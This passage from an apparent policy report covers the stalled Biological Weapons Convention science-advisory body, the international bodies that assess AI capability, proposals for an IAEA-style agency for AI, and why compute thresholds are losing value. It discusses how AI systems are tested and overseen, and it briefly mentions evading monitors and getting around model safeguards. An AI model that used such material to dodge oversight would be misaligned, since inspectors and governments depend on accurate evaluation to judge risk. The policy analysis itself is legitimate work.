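The small committee, called the Reporting Committee, would have up to 25 members, serving as individuals rather than as representatives of their governments. It would meet twice a year for three days each time. Under the draft, its members would come from universities, research institutes, industry and military organisations. They would turn the Review Group's discussion into a report with findings and recommendations. Member countries' regular dues would pay for committee members' travel, so that experts from poorer countries could attend.

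To study a subject more closely, the members could set up a temporary working group of up to 15 people, including outside specialists. The October draft would create the group through a "silence procedure", in which a proposal passes unless a government objects before a deadline. The group would also need funding. In February 2026 delegates agreed that a new group should have 60 days' notice before it met, or less if its members consented, according to CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). They had considered allowing "emergency" meetings but dropped the idea because they would have had to define an emergency.

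The mechanism would also produce a broad study for each review conference. In August 2026 negotiators settled the rest of the reporting schedule. The Review Group would report to the members every year, and the review conference would receive a compilation covering five years.

The two standing bodies would together have ten days of regular meetings a year, or 50 days in a five-year cycle. The working group has had 60 days to negotiate its report, although that time had to cover all seven subjects. Ten days is enough to review a handful of well-prepared topics. Following a field with important results every month would take staff who read all year round, and the draft is unclear about how many. One annex gives the support unit three extra people for the science mechanism, while another gives it three for both mechanisms and various other new duties. In February the delegates agreed on the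 paragraph about expanding the unit but left the numbers blank.

The mechanism would only advise. The draft states that it "is not intended to possess decision-making authority". Its experts could report that a development posed a significant risk and recommend a response. The text sets no level of capability at which members must act, and it does not let any of the three bodies declare that a technology has crossed such a level. Under the wording being discussed in August, the experts would report on developments at the members' request.

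The wording of a question shapes the advice experts give, and experts often know of something relevant that officials didn't know to ask about. Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports, warned in *Slow progress at the Eighth Session and some reflections on science advice* (2026) that many delegates think of advice as simply officials asking a question and experts answering it. The October draft lets the mechanism propose its own topics, but only within broad themes that the governments choose.

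### The last 6.5 per cent

Negotiators mark text in the draft green if they have agreed it in a formal session and yellow if they have agreed it only in informal talks. About 70 per cent of the draft was green in February 2026. After the August session, the support unit calculated that green and yellow text together made up 93.5 per cent of the draft, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The latest version has 33 pages, so the disputed text would fill about two.

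Agreement is further off than the percentage suggests. Delegations can go back on yellow text. On the first morning in August, they refused in public to confirm wording they had accepted in private, and the chair, Ambassador Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer of Brazil, asked what the point was of sending people to the informal talks. Even the green text is provisional, because no country has to stand by any paragraph unless the whole report is adopted. The two pages also contain the issues the delegates had found hardest.

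One problem is consensus itself. Some countries want the text to specify that the review conference will choose the mechanism's themes "by consensus", while others say a working group should not tell the conference how to take decisions. The same phrase came up in the paragraph on whether to renew the mechanism's mandate, where it could allow a single country to close the mechanism. Governments usually need agreement to abolish a body, but this one would expire unless every country agreed to renew it.

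Meyer set the phrase aside for later, along with the role of the annual meeting of the treaty's members. If that meeting could receive the scientists' findings and assign them new topics, members could respond to an advance within a year or so. Some delegations want to keep such powers for the review conference. The United Nations' *4th Meeting, 9th Session of the Working Group*, a machine transcript from 18 August, records the disagreement. The United States proposed that the committee report every year to the annual meeting. Britain agreed with the American wording, arguing that advice on emerging science would lose much of its value if members held five reports for one conference. Russia and Cuba called the extra paragraph unnecessary and objected to involving the annual meeting. Iran wanted the committee's consolidated report to go first to the Review Group, where every country would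 have an expert, and only then to the review conference.

The compromise on annual reports came the next day. It avoids the worst delay but does not specify what the annual meeting may do once it has a report.

Delegations also disagreed about how to choose the experts. Most of those that spoke wanted the text to promise fair geographical representation and gender balance. Niger wanted the text to require the outcome rather than just an effort towards it, Iran preferred a reference to equal opportunities for men and women, and the United States opposed all of this language and was the only delegation that refused to join a consensus. Delegates also asked what would happen to an expert who hid a conflict of interest, but found no answer. By the end of the week they had agreed on three paragraphs about the Reporting Committee's membership, including how to fill vacancies, but not on parts of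 the paragraph about who would lead the mechanism. It is also unclear what would happen if a review conference could not agree on 25 names.

The hardest dispute is over export controls and has nothing directly to do with science advice. Article X of the convention gives members the right to take part in the fullest possible exchange of biological equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful purposes, while Article III forbids them to help anyone acquire biological weapons. When one country refuses to sell another a fermenter, the seller can cite Article III and the would-be buyer Article X. Importing countries want a way to challenge refusals, and some want the text to deal with "unilateral coercive measures", a UN phrase that mostly means economic sanctions. Exporting countries insist on deciding for themselves what is safe to sell.

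This dispute affects the science mechanism because the two mechanisms are being negotiated together. Negotiators have even reordered paragraphs so that the two decisions mirror each other. A government that cares mainly about access to technology has little reason to approve the science body first, because it would lose leverage. In August the delegates agreed on a paragraph about restrictions on transfers by referring back to what earlier conferences had said, but one of its sub-paragraphs remained unresolved.

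CBW Events names two delegations, Iran and Russia, that raised objections in recent sessions while the vast majority broadly supported the draft. A week before the August meeting, ministers from the two countries promised closer cooperation in international forums and mentioned the convention specifically. Russia has not rejected a science mechanism outright, and in 2025 it submitted a paper on the principles such a mechanism should follow. But in August it withheld approval from several yellow paragraphs about the mechanism until others confirmed a paragraph in a different annex. It said it was only doing what another delegation had done.

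The United States was also difficult, though not consistently. It supported more frequent science reports, but it questioned references to "legally-binding" verification, tried to delete a mention of Chinese-backed biosecurity guidelines, and objected to letting donors outside the treaty, such as the European Union, pay into the cooperation fund. No one else who spoke about the fund in the main session supported the American objection, and the Netherlands warned that it would be unlikely to contribute if the EU could not.

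The group's final session opened on 7 December 2026 and was due to end on 11 December. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat* reported on the opening day that Guterres had urged the delegates to reach consensus that week. They had not yet agreed on the report. Even if they do, the mechanism won't exist until a review conference or a special conference creates it. Meyer wants the 2027 conference to be able to put parts of the report into effect immediately, because anything it sends for further work might have to wait until the next one, in 2032.

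### Which explanations hold up

The obvious reason is that the convention's members decide by consensus, so one objection can block a proposal. If each of the 189 members independently had a hypothetical 1 per cent chance of objecting, a proposal would pass only about 15 per cent of the time. Real governments don't act independently, and most avoid being the only one to object, but the calculation shows why a widely supported proposal can stall for years. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention also try for consensus, but they can fall back on a two-thirds vote. They used one in 2018 to let their organisation identify who had carried out chemical attacks.

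The drafters of the Chemical Weapons Convention wrote a science board into the treaty in the early 1990s, so its member states never had to reach a separate agreement, or outvote anyone, to create one. Negotiators for the Biological Weapons Convention have to create such a body and settle its powers at a time when Russia and the Western countries agree on very little. They decide by consensus, which makes change difficult in either direction and helps keep the 1972 arrangement in place.

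The dispute over exports explains why the science text can't go ahead alone. It probably doesn't fully explain why the convention has no body that tracks science, since Russia and Iran also disagreed with other members about the science reports themselves. Even without the export dispute, delegates would still have to decide how much a group of experts may tell members without every government's approval.

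Industrial secrecy is a much smaller part of the reason the convention has no such body. It was a serious objection in 2001, because inspectors would have entered companies' laboratories. Drug companies have little to fear from the experts now proposed, who would have no right to enter any site and could do most of their work from published research. The draft also provides for promises of confidentiality where needed.

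The secrecy problem helps explain the interest in using AI for verification. In September 2025 President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system. Software that compared trade records, publications and satellite images might find inconsistencies without anyone entering a laboratory. According to the Georgetown article, AI could help with drafting declarations and with off-site analysis, provided that nobody treats it as the judge of whether a state has complied. DiEuliis, Annett and Giordano (2025), writing for the US National Defense University, warn that a government could use AI to model what monitors can detect and then keep its activities below that threshold.

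Such a system would exist to catch states that were cheating, so it would not track science. It also has no agreed place in the treaty yet. The October draft proposes another working group on verification, which would report to the conference after next. That group would discuss "legally binding measures", a phrase that American diplomats were questioning in August.

Lack of money limits how good the mechanism could be, but it is hardly the reason the mechanism doesn't exist. Ten days of meetings, 25 travellers and a few extra staff would cost very little by arms control standards, and the chemical weapons organisation already employs several hundred people. But some members don't pay even their present dues, and the draft suggests payment plans for those that haven't paid in full for three or more years in a row. Lack of money also affects the talks. In August several delegations had only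 one person available most of the time, while up to five small groups were meeting on separate subjects.

The remaining reason is the lack of anything useful to count. IDSA (2023), an Indian defence institute, explains why the methods that work for plutonium and nerve agents work poorly for biology. Negotiators could list dangerous organisms, but the list would take a long time to draw up and would miss any new organism. They could also set quantities above which a laboratory must declare its stock, but living things multiply. A culture that doubles every half hour grows nearly 17 million times larger in 12 hours, so the amount in a freezer on the day of an inspection is a poor guide to what the laboratory could have a week later. Equipment is also a poor guide, because vessels that grow harmful bacteria can also brew beer.

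The lack of numbers is a good reason not to have a biological version of the nuclear inspectorate, but a poor reason not to have a science board. The chemical board keeps no running count either, and it can still tell governments that automated laboratories are making purchases a less reliable warning sign. The lack of numbers does affect the kind of warning biologists could give. They could describe which obstacles had fallen and for whom, and members would have to decide whether the description was alarming enough to act on.

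### Whether an advisory body would be worth having

In *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, Lewis (2026) describes calls for an international agreement on AI and biological weapons as "disconnected from reality". Lewis thinks such agreements need a shared fear, like the one the Cuban missile crisis produced, and a shared belief that something must be done about it. China and Russia seem unwilling to discuss the risks of AI seriously with the United States. Each additional country in the negotiations makes a deal less likely, so the United Nations is the wrong place to begin.

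Lewis also thinks the danger is smaller than it sounds, because biological weapons would remain unpredictable, difficult to deploy and liable to infect their users even if AI helped someone design a more sophisticated one. But the article's history is too reassuring. It mentions biological weapons being used only at a salad bar and in a subway car, and omits Japan's attacks on Chinese towns in the Second World War and the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001. The risk of infecting themselves also deters governments more than it would deter a group that didn't care.

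Lewis is criticising the idea of a new agreement on AI. He favours asking how existing treaties, including the Biological Weapons Convention, need to be supplemented, and a science mechanism would be one such supplement. But his remarks about the number of participants still apply. If 189 governments can each send an expert and the body has to agree on its reports, it could easily produce paragraphs too vague for anyone to object to.

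Supporters don't claim that the mechanism would prevent an attack. *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, calls the progress on annual reports after delegates moved into smaller groups encouraging, but says new bodies will matter only if members give them expertise, resources and political support. Bencini sees the two mechanisms as the first step towards the institution the convention has never had. Meyer opened the August session by citing reports of viruses designed with AI, and warned of a widening gap between what scientists can do and what governments understand. Many smaller countries have few specialists who could interpret such a result, so even a cautious shared account of the science would be better than 189 governments relying on newspapers or on whichever large power briefs them.

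The supporters' strongest point is the rule on minority views. If 24 committee members thought that a new method had removed an important obstacle and one did not, the October draft would require the report to include the disagreement. Readers could then see how the experts divided, which a bland agreed sentence would not show. But the dissenter could still block the whole report, because adopting it requires consensus.

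Bencini told the August session that if the talks failed in December, the whole process risked "imploding" and governments would not repeat the work. Guthrie heard individual delegates wonder whether to try elsewhere, and suggested the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of biological weapons. Scientific advice would fit there because it could help investigators look into alleged attacks. The Protocol also has no equivalent of Article X, so nobody could demand a deal on technology transfer in return.

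## Who watches AI capability internationally, and what they cannot see

The UN secretary-general, a UN panel of scientists, a separate international group of experts and a network of government institutes all report on what AI can do, but there is no treaty on AI weapons for them to serve, whereas biological weapons have a treaty but no science body. None of the four can make a company or a government show it anything, and nobody has to act on what they report.

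### Two UN reports and the military line

Each year the UN secretary-general reports to the General Assembly on scientific developments that could affect weapons and disarmament. The 2025 edition, *Current developments in science and technology*, covers AI, drones, computing, biology, chemistry, space and new materials in 17 pages. UN staff compile it from published work, much of it by the UN's own disarmament research institute, and cite an article in *The New Yorker* for AI's role in discovering drugs.

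The short passage on AI and biological weapons warns that protein-design tools may help people make agents that get past export controls, and that AI may lower the expertise a weapon-maker needs. It adds that AI companies and some national institutes have begun to assess these risks. The secretary-general's staff therefore know that assessments exist, but the Assembly asked them only for an updated report, which gives them no right to see unpublished results.

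The UN has separate discussions on military AI. In December 2024 the General Assembly asked for a report on military AI, which the secretary-general prepared from governments' submissions. Governments are unlikely to describe their best systems in such submissions. Diplomats have also spent years discussing weapons that choose their own targets, in a group that works by consensus. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that on 24 November 2026 the secretary-general, António Guterres, was still asking the Security Council for negotiations on a binding treaty to begin. Such a treaty would cover weapons that contain AI, but not a chatbot that helped someone make an older kind of weapon.

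The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is newer and has far more scientific expertise. The UN General Assembly created it in August 2025 through a resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025). Under the resolution, the panel's 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist, co-chair it. The United States and China each have two members, and Russia has one.

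The resolution asks the panel for one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year that analyses existing research. The panel can add shorter briefs on particular themes, and its chairs can update the Assembly up to twice a year. The resolution does not let the panel demand data, question a company or test a model. The panel presents its report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly conference of up to two days. Governments exchange views there, and the conference's chairs write a summary.

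The preamble also limits both the panel and the Dialogue to "the non-military domain". The panel explains how it applies this limit in section 4.2 of its first report, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (July 2026). It leaves out military applications, autonomous weapons, and the malicious use of chemistry and biology so far as that use concerns the military.

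The panel is therefore allowed to ask whether an AI model would help a terrorist make a biological weapon, but not whether it would help an army make the same weapon. This division is awkward because the model has the same abilities in both cases, and a state programme may gain more from them than a novice would. Guterres told the Security Council that the line between civilian and military technology was blurring. Together, the two UN reports cover both civilian and military uses, but the report on military uses contains less science.

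Even within its remit, the panel has little to report about weapons so far. It lists the misuse of chemical and biological technology by non-state groups among its evidence gaps. It writes that studies show AI is lowering the expertise such groups need, but that the extent of the risk remains poorly understood. Its planned briefs cover the environment, child safety, the effectiveness of governance, and uses of AI in fields from space to financial markets. None is about weapons, although the panel could add one.

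### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers weapons in much more detail and has no connection to the General Assembly. It began at a summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, where governments agreed to commission a shared review of the science. The British government runs the secretariat, and more than 30 countries and international organisations have nominated advisers. Full editions came out in January 2025 and February 2026, with two shorter updates in between. The writers decide its content and don't recommend policies, and governments don't have to respond to it.

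Bengio also chairs this report, and the UN panel cites its 2026 edition for several of the panel's main points, including the claim that companies know much more than governments about the safety of their models. When both documents reach the same conclusion, they therefore sometimes provide only one piece of evidence. The UN panel's contribution is mostly political. The General Assembly appointed its members, who come from every region, so it is harder for a government to dismiss the findings as someone else's.

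One dissenter can't stop either group from publishing, which is an advantage over the science body that diplomats have been negotiating for the Biological Weapons Convention. The UN panel's report represents a broad consensus, and no member has to endorse every point in it.

A yearly expert review is slow for this subject. When the experts finish writing, an ability may exist only in one company's closed model, and it could reach open-weight models before the next edition. Shorter updates help, but reviewers still have to wait for someone else to publish a result.

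### The institutes that run tests

Members of the fourth body do observe AI models directly. Since 2024 several governments have linked the institutes they set up to test advanced AI. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists ten members, not including China: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

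After a meeting in San Diego, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its new coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name is fairly accurate, because the network studies how to test models and does not rule on whether they are dangerous.

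One of the network's joint exercises examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The third exercise tested agents, AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with software tools. It covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, according to the Australian government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). Cybersecurity is relevant to weapons, but the aim was to find good ways of testing agents rather than to determine how close any of them was to a dangerous level. UK AISI's list of participants in the third exercise includes every member of the network except the United States, where most of the leading models come from.

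In 2026 the network met in Seoul and completed its first guidance on good practice. The guidance covers how outside testers should choose benchmarks, keep results comparable and bring out the best a model can do (elicitation). This is useful because if two institutes prompt the same model differently, one may find an ability that the other misses, and a government comparing their results would not know whether the model or the method differed.

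Canada's institute published a companion piece that argues for as much openness about tests as possible, except for test questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards and details of how testers got around a model's safeguards. Attackers could use both. These exceptions are reasonable, but they make the technology harder for others to follow. The secretary-general's staff, the UN panel and the International AI Safety Report all rely mainly on published research, and testers have good reason not to publish the details that matter most for weapons.

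The network has no regular reporting duty comparable to the panel's, and no common recipient for its findings. Individual governments can still use what their own institutes learn, as Britain does with its tests of cyber capability. In another companion piece, France's institute advises testers with limited resources to first identify which decision a test will inform, and for whom, but the network as a whole has no such decision to inform yet.

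### Who holds the evidence

The UN panel says in its report that AI capabilities are advancing faster than the ability to measure or govern them. Its first reason is that outsiders have limited access. Companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and although the law requires some disclosures, government experts mostly see the data that developers choose to share. Without standard, independent assessment of the kind that drug and aircraft makers face, the panel writes, assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill".

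Most of these developers are in the United States and China. According to the United Nations panel, institutions in the two countries produced 94 of the 107 notable AI models of 2025, and private organisations produced 91 per cent of all 107. The two countries also had 90 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters.

Sharing every test result with every government would not be enough. The panel finds that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the technical expertise to assess frontier models. It also cites a UN estimate that 118 countries take no part in the major discussions on governing AI. An international body with universal membership would therefore depend on tests by a small group of governments, some of which have domestic AI companies to protect. Smaller countries would have to trust those governments, much as they now have to trust the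 companies.

Secrecy makes this worse on the military side. A government that finds an AI model useful for weapons work has good reason to keep quiet, as governments that knew about the Novichok nerve agents did. The United States and China have a further reason because they are rivals, and a thorough test shows what a model can do as well as whether it is safe. An American company that gave its results to a body with Chinese experts would be showing a competitor how capable its models are, and Chinese companies have the same worry about American experts.

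The chemical weapons organisation's scientists report to governments that have already agreed on what they are trying to prevent and can change the list of controlled chemicals in response. The UN panel has no treaty behind it and no such list. If companies gave it all their test results, it would know much more, but it would still have no agreed threshold for issuing a warning, and no one would have a duty to respond. A treaty without access to the results would be worse, because its experts couldn't tell whether anyone had crossed the threshold it set.

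### The proposals of autumn 2026

Governments and companies proposed ways to fill these gaps in autumn 2026. In September, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). At the end of the month, large AI companies went to the White House to sign what Euronews called a "moral" agreement to control themselves (*Les géants de l'IA signent à la Maison-Blanche un accord "moral" d'autocontrôle*, 2026).

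The Paris Call of 9 November, produced at a meeting hosted by President Emmanuel Macron of France, went into more detail. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives the full text. The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with particular attention to misuse in cyber attacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to build a shared public repository. They also want rapid alerts about serious incidents and "precursor signals of serious harm".

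Those alerts would be the nearest thing to an international warning system for dangerous AI capability. But the text does not define a precursor signal, and the signatories commit only to exploring whether a mechanism for cooperation would help. One paragraph promises "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation", but the paragraph on developers' obligations asks them to support such testing only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". A company that thought a test inappropriate could refuse it and still claim to have complied.

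Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reported that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, considers the declaration weak, and noted that it sets no shared limits on risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but as of 10 November the United States, China, Google and Meta had not. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, did take part in the discussions. A repository without results from Google or from Chinese developers, who publish some of the most competitive open-weight models, would give a poor picture of the frontier.

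Sources differ on how many signed. Stanciuc counted six countries and ten companies, while the Dutch government listed nine countries, including Britain and Japan, and nine companies. According to allAfrica (2026), Macron two weeks later counted 18 national leaders and 11 from the AI industry, and suggested that only those who accept the principles should have access to markets. Such a rule would be a real penalty for refusing if a large enough market adopted it.

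At a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November, Guterres asked governments to start work on a multilateral framework for managing AI risk, with common approaches to testing, basic transparency and independent evaluation of advanced models. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that he wanted the framework within a year and with credible oversight, and that he also asked for more openness about serious incidents and near misses.

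A year is probably enough to agree on common testing methods, since the network of institutes has already written some of the guidance, but it is very little time to agree on independent oversight. After almost four years, biological weapons negotiators still had not settled the powers of a purely advisory committee when their final session opened in December 2026. Guterres leaves office at the end of that month, so his successor will have to hold governments to the deadline.

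### An IAEA for AI

Many people who want stronger oversight would model it on the International Atomic Energy Agency. In September 2026, a candidate to succeed Guterres as UN secretary-general called for AI to be regulated like nuclear weapons (AFP, *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons*, 2026). Researchers have made similar proposals for years. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes the nuclear and chemical treaties as the strongest precedents for AI because they combine legal duties with technical inspections. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

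An AI agency with a right of access would not depend on goodwill, and it would report its findings to a board of governments that could act on them. It could also test models for countries that can't do so themselves. The IAEA helps its members use nuclear energy as well as checking on them, and an AI agency could offer something similar. Participants in Bridgetown asked for shared regional pools of AI chips, and providing these might persuade poorer countries to join.

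Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, opposed global control of AI in a July 2026 interview with the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti, according to its article *Гросси выступил против глобального контроля над искусственным интеллектом* (2026).

Governments do not agree on how dangerous AI is. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) notes that some scholars contrast this with 1945, when the bombing of Hiroshima left little doubt about what the new weapon could do. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which defends the proposal in its title, replies that independent tests can supply the evidence, for example by measuring how much a model adds to someone's biological or cyber abilities. This is partly circular, because governments would need access to run tests convincing enough to produce agreement, but would need some agreement before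 granting that access. National institutes could break the circle by publishing results that rivals can reproduce.

AI capability would also be harder to inspect than nuclear material. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that inspectors must be as capable as the people they inspect to verify capability, but not to verify physical material. An inspector can weigh plutonium without knowing how to design a bomb. The paper slightly overstates the difference, because some AI results are easy to check. If an AI agent breaks into a test network, anyone can see that it got in. But when a model fails a test, only a skilled tester can judge whether it lacks the ability or would have passed with a better prompt. An agency would therefore need the kind of staff that AI companies compete to hire.

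The time needed to build such a system also counts against the idea. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the nuclear system took decades to build and still has significant gaps. The IAEA opened in 1957, twelve years after Hiroshima, followed by the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 and the Additional Protocol in 1997. Even a mature agency needs powerful states to cooperate, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) observes that governments find agreements of this kind hard to enforce when international tensions are high.

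The nuclear bargain may be the worst fit for AI. The five recognised nuclear powers are exempt from the full inspections that other members must accept, and they admit inspectors only to civilian sites they choose. The same terms for AI would exempt the United States and China, which have almost all the models worth inspecting. Supporters of AI inspections would have to persuade both countries to accept stricter terms than the nuclear powers ever did.

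In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a looser design, an International AI Organisation that would borrow from the bodies overseeing civil aviation, shipping and money laundering. It would certify whether a country's own regulators met a common standard, and leave those regulators to deal with the companies. Other countries could refuse AI products from places without a certificate, which resembles Macron's suggestion about access to markets. A large power would find this easier to accept because foreign inspectors would not enter its laboratories. But the agency would also learn less, since it would find out how well a regulator worked and not necessarily what the newest model could do.

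The most common objection to the comparison is that AI is software, which inspectors cannot weigh or lock up. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* accepts this objection for finished models but not for training, which at the frontier takes very expensive equipment and a great deal of electricity. If recent growth continued, a leading training run in 2030 would be 10,000 times larger than GPT-4's and would draw 5 gigawatts, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. Inspectors could find such a site and count its chips. The count would help them assess weapons risk only to the extent that a model's abilities follow the computing power used to train it.

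## Computing power as a warning sign, and why it is losing value

Several AI laws impose legal duties on developers who train a model with more than a set amount of computation, called a compute threshold. Computation is counted in single arithmetic operations, such as one multiplication. Training a large model takes so many operations that lawmakers write the thresholds as powers of ten, such as 10^25, which is a one followed by 25 zeros.

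A developer has to book chips before it starts training, so it knows in advance roughly how much computation it will use. A government can therefore learn about a model months before anyone could test it. Computation on this scale is also expensive, so a high threshold exempts universities and most small companies.

Computing power also used to be a fair guide to a model's ability. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, found that each tenfold increase in efficiently used computation cut a language model's error in predicting text by about a tenth. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) describes how patterns like this one, together with reports that some abilities appeared only in larger models, made it natural for officials to fear the moment a developer crossed a certain amount of computation.

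A compute threshold is therefore an indirect proxy for weapons risk. Regulators use computation to estimate how well a model predicts text, assume that good prediction brings general ability, and assume that general ability would help someone make a weapon.

### Working out the number

Developers and regulators estimate the computation for the main stage of training with a rule of thumb:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

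A token is a piece of text, usually a short word or part of a longer one. Running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text, the sum is:

6 × 10^11 × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24

This is just under the European Union's threshold of 10^25. Training on 17 trillion tokens would put the model over it, although 13 per cent more text would be unlikely to make much difference to an attacker. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those parameters count towards the computation. The size of a model's file is therefore a poor guide to how much computation was used to train it.

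An outsider can also estimate the number of operations from the hardware. A data centre with 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second and kept 40 per cent busy, would reach 10^25 operations in about 29 days and 10^26 in nine and a half months. But the outsider would have to know that all the chips were working on the same model.

### What the thresholds trigger

Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. It must also test the model, assess and reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. A developer can argue that its model doesn't pose a systemic risk. The Commission can classify a model below the threshold as posing one, or change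 the threshold.

California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 with a threshold of 10^26 operations, counting both the original training and later additions such as fine-tuning. Developers of models above the threshold must publish a report when they release one and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model helps someone make weapons. Ziosi (2026) explains in *Trust but Verify* that the law is meant to generate evidence for later policy by letting companies design their own precautions and giving government bodies power to check their claims.

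New York's RAISE Act uses the same 10^26 threshold, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has also passed a law on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

The American states took their threshold from President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023. Developers had to report training runs above 10^26 operations to the federal government, along with how they protected the model and what their safety tests had found. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousand times lower. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

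Gupta and Reddie point out that the order was meant to prevent particular harms, such as non-experts making biological weapons, but that its trigger was an amount of computation. They think this made the policy easy to abandon. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued export rules for chips and trained models that also relied on computation. Within four months, under the new administration, the department announced it would rescind them because they burdened industry and damaged diplomatic relations. In December 2025 the administration approved sales of high-end Nvidia chips to selected customers in China. Officials had never specified which weapons risk the computation thresholds represented, so they didn't have to show that the risk had gone away.

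### How efficiency erodes a fixed threshold

Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), estimated that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. A developer can then reach the same level of ability with about a sixth of the computation it would have needed a year earlier. After three years, a model that once took 10^26 operations would take:

10^26 ÷ 6^3 = 10^26 ÷ 216 ≈ 5 × 10^23

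That is a twentieth of the EU's threshold. At the same rate, an ability that first needed 10^26 operations would need less than 10^25 after about 15 months. The true rate is uncertain, but even if the requirement fell threefold a year, a tenfold drop would take only a little over two years.

On 4 December 2026, Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, gave the clearest evidence so far that this has happened. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Outsiders had usually overestimated the amount. According to 凤凰网, Kaplan also thinks a developer could in future stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations in a single training run.

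California's definition of a frontier model therefore leaves out some models that were at the frontier when they appeared. It may still cover Anthropic's largest models, since "most" is consistent with the top models having used more than 10^26, as one commenter noted under *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. The post itself is about international agreements. Some proposals for slowing AI down rely on inspectors watching every computing cluster large enough to train a dangerous model, and these would work for less time if smaller clusters are enough.

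Since June 2026 Anthropic has called for lowering the American threshold to 10^25. In October the technology investor David Sacks objected that a draft bill with this threshold, which he attributed to Anthropic, would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

Sacks is probably right that many more companies will cross 10^25, since chips are getting cheaper. Whether that is a flaw in the threshold depends on its purpose. If training methods become six times as efficient each year, a start-up using 10^25 operations in late 2029 could match a model that would have taken 2 × 10^27 with the methods of late 2026. The start-up would not be at the frontier, so a law aimed only at the leaders should leave it out. But help with a weapon is still dangerous when more companies can offer it, unless the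 extra years have given defenders time to prepare.

### Computation that the thresholds miss

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict a huge quantity of text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks such as maths problems and programming, and the training strengthens whatever led to success. This second stage can improve a model a great deal. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by the blogger thezvi (2026), points out that OpenAI's figures show little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Nearly all of the company's progress in that period came from later training and from models that reason at length before answering.

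The Californian and European laws include reinforcement learning in the total, so in principle they cover this stage, but they don't count the experiments a company runs to find a better method. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes companies spending heavily on such experiments before starting a long training run. It also notes that xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet assessments did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals.

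The thresholds also don't count the computation used to run a model after training. Producing one token takes roughly two operations per parameter, so the model with 100 billion parameters would need about 2 × 10^17 operations to write a million tokens. Training it took 45 million times as much computation. Someone with a copy could therefore run it on a problem for weeks, or run thousands of copies at once, without approaching any legal threshold. The extra computation helps most when a computer can check each attempt, as with attack code, and much less when each attempt takes a week in a laboratory.

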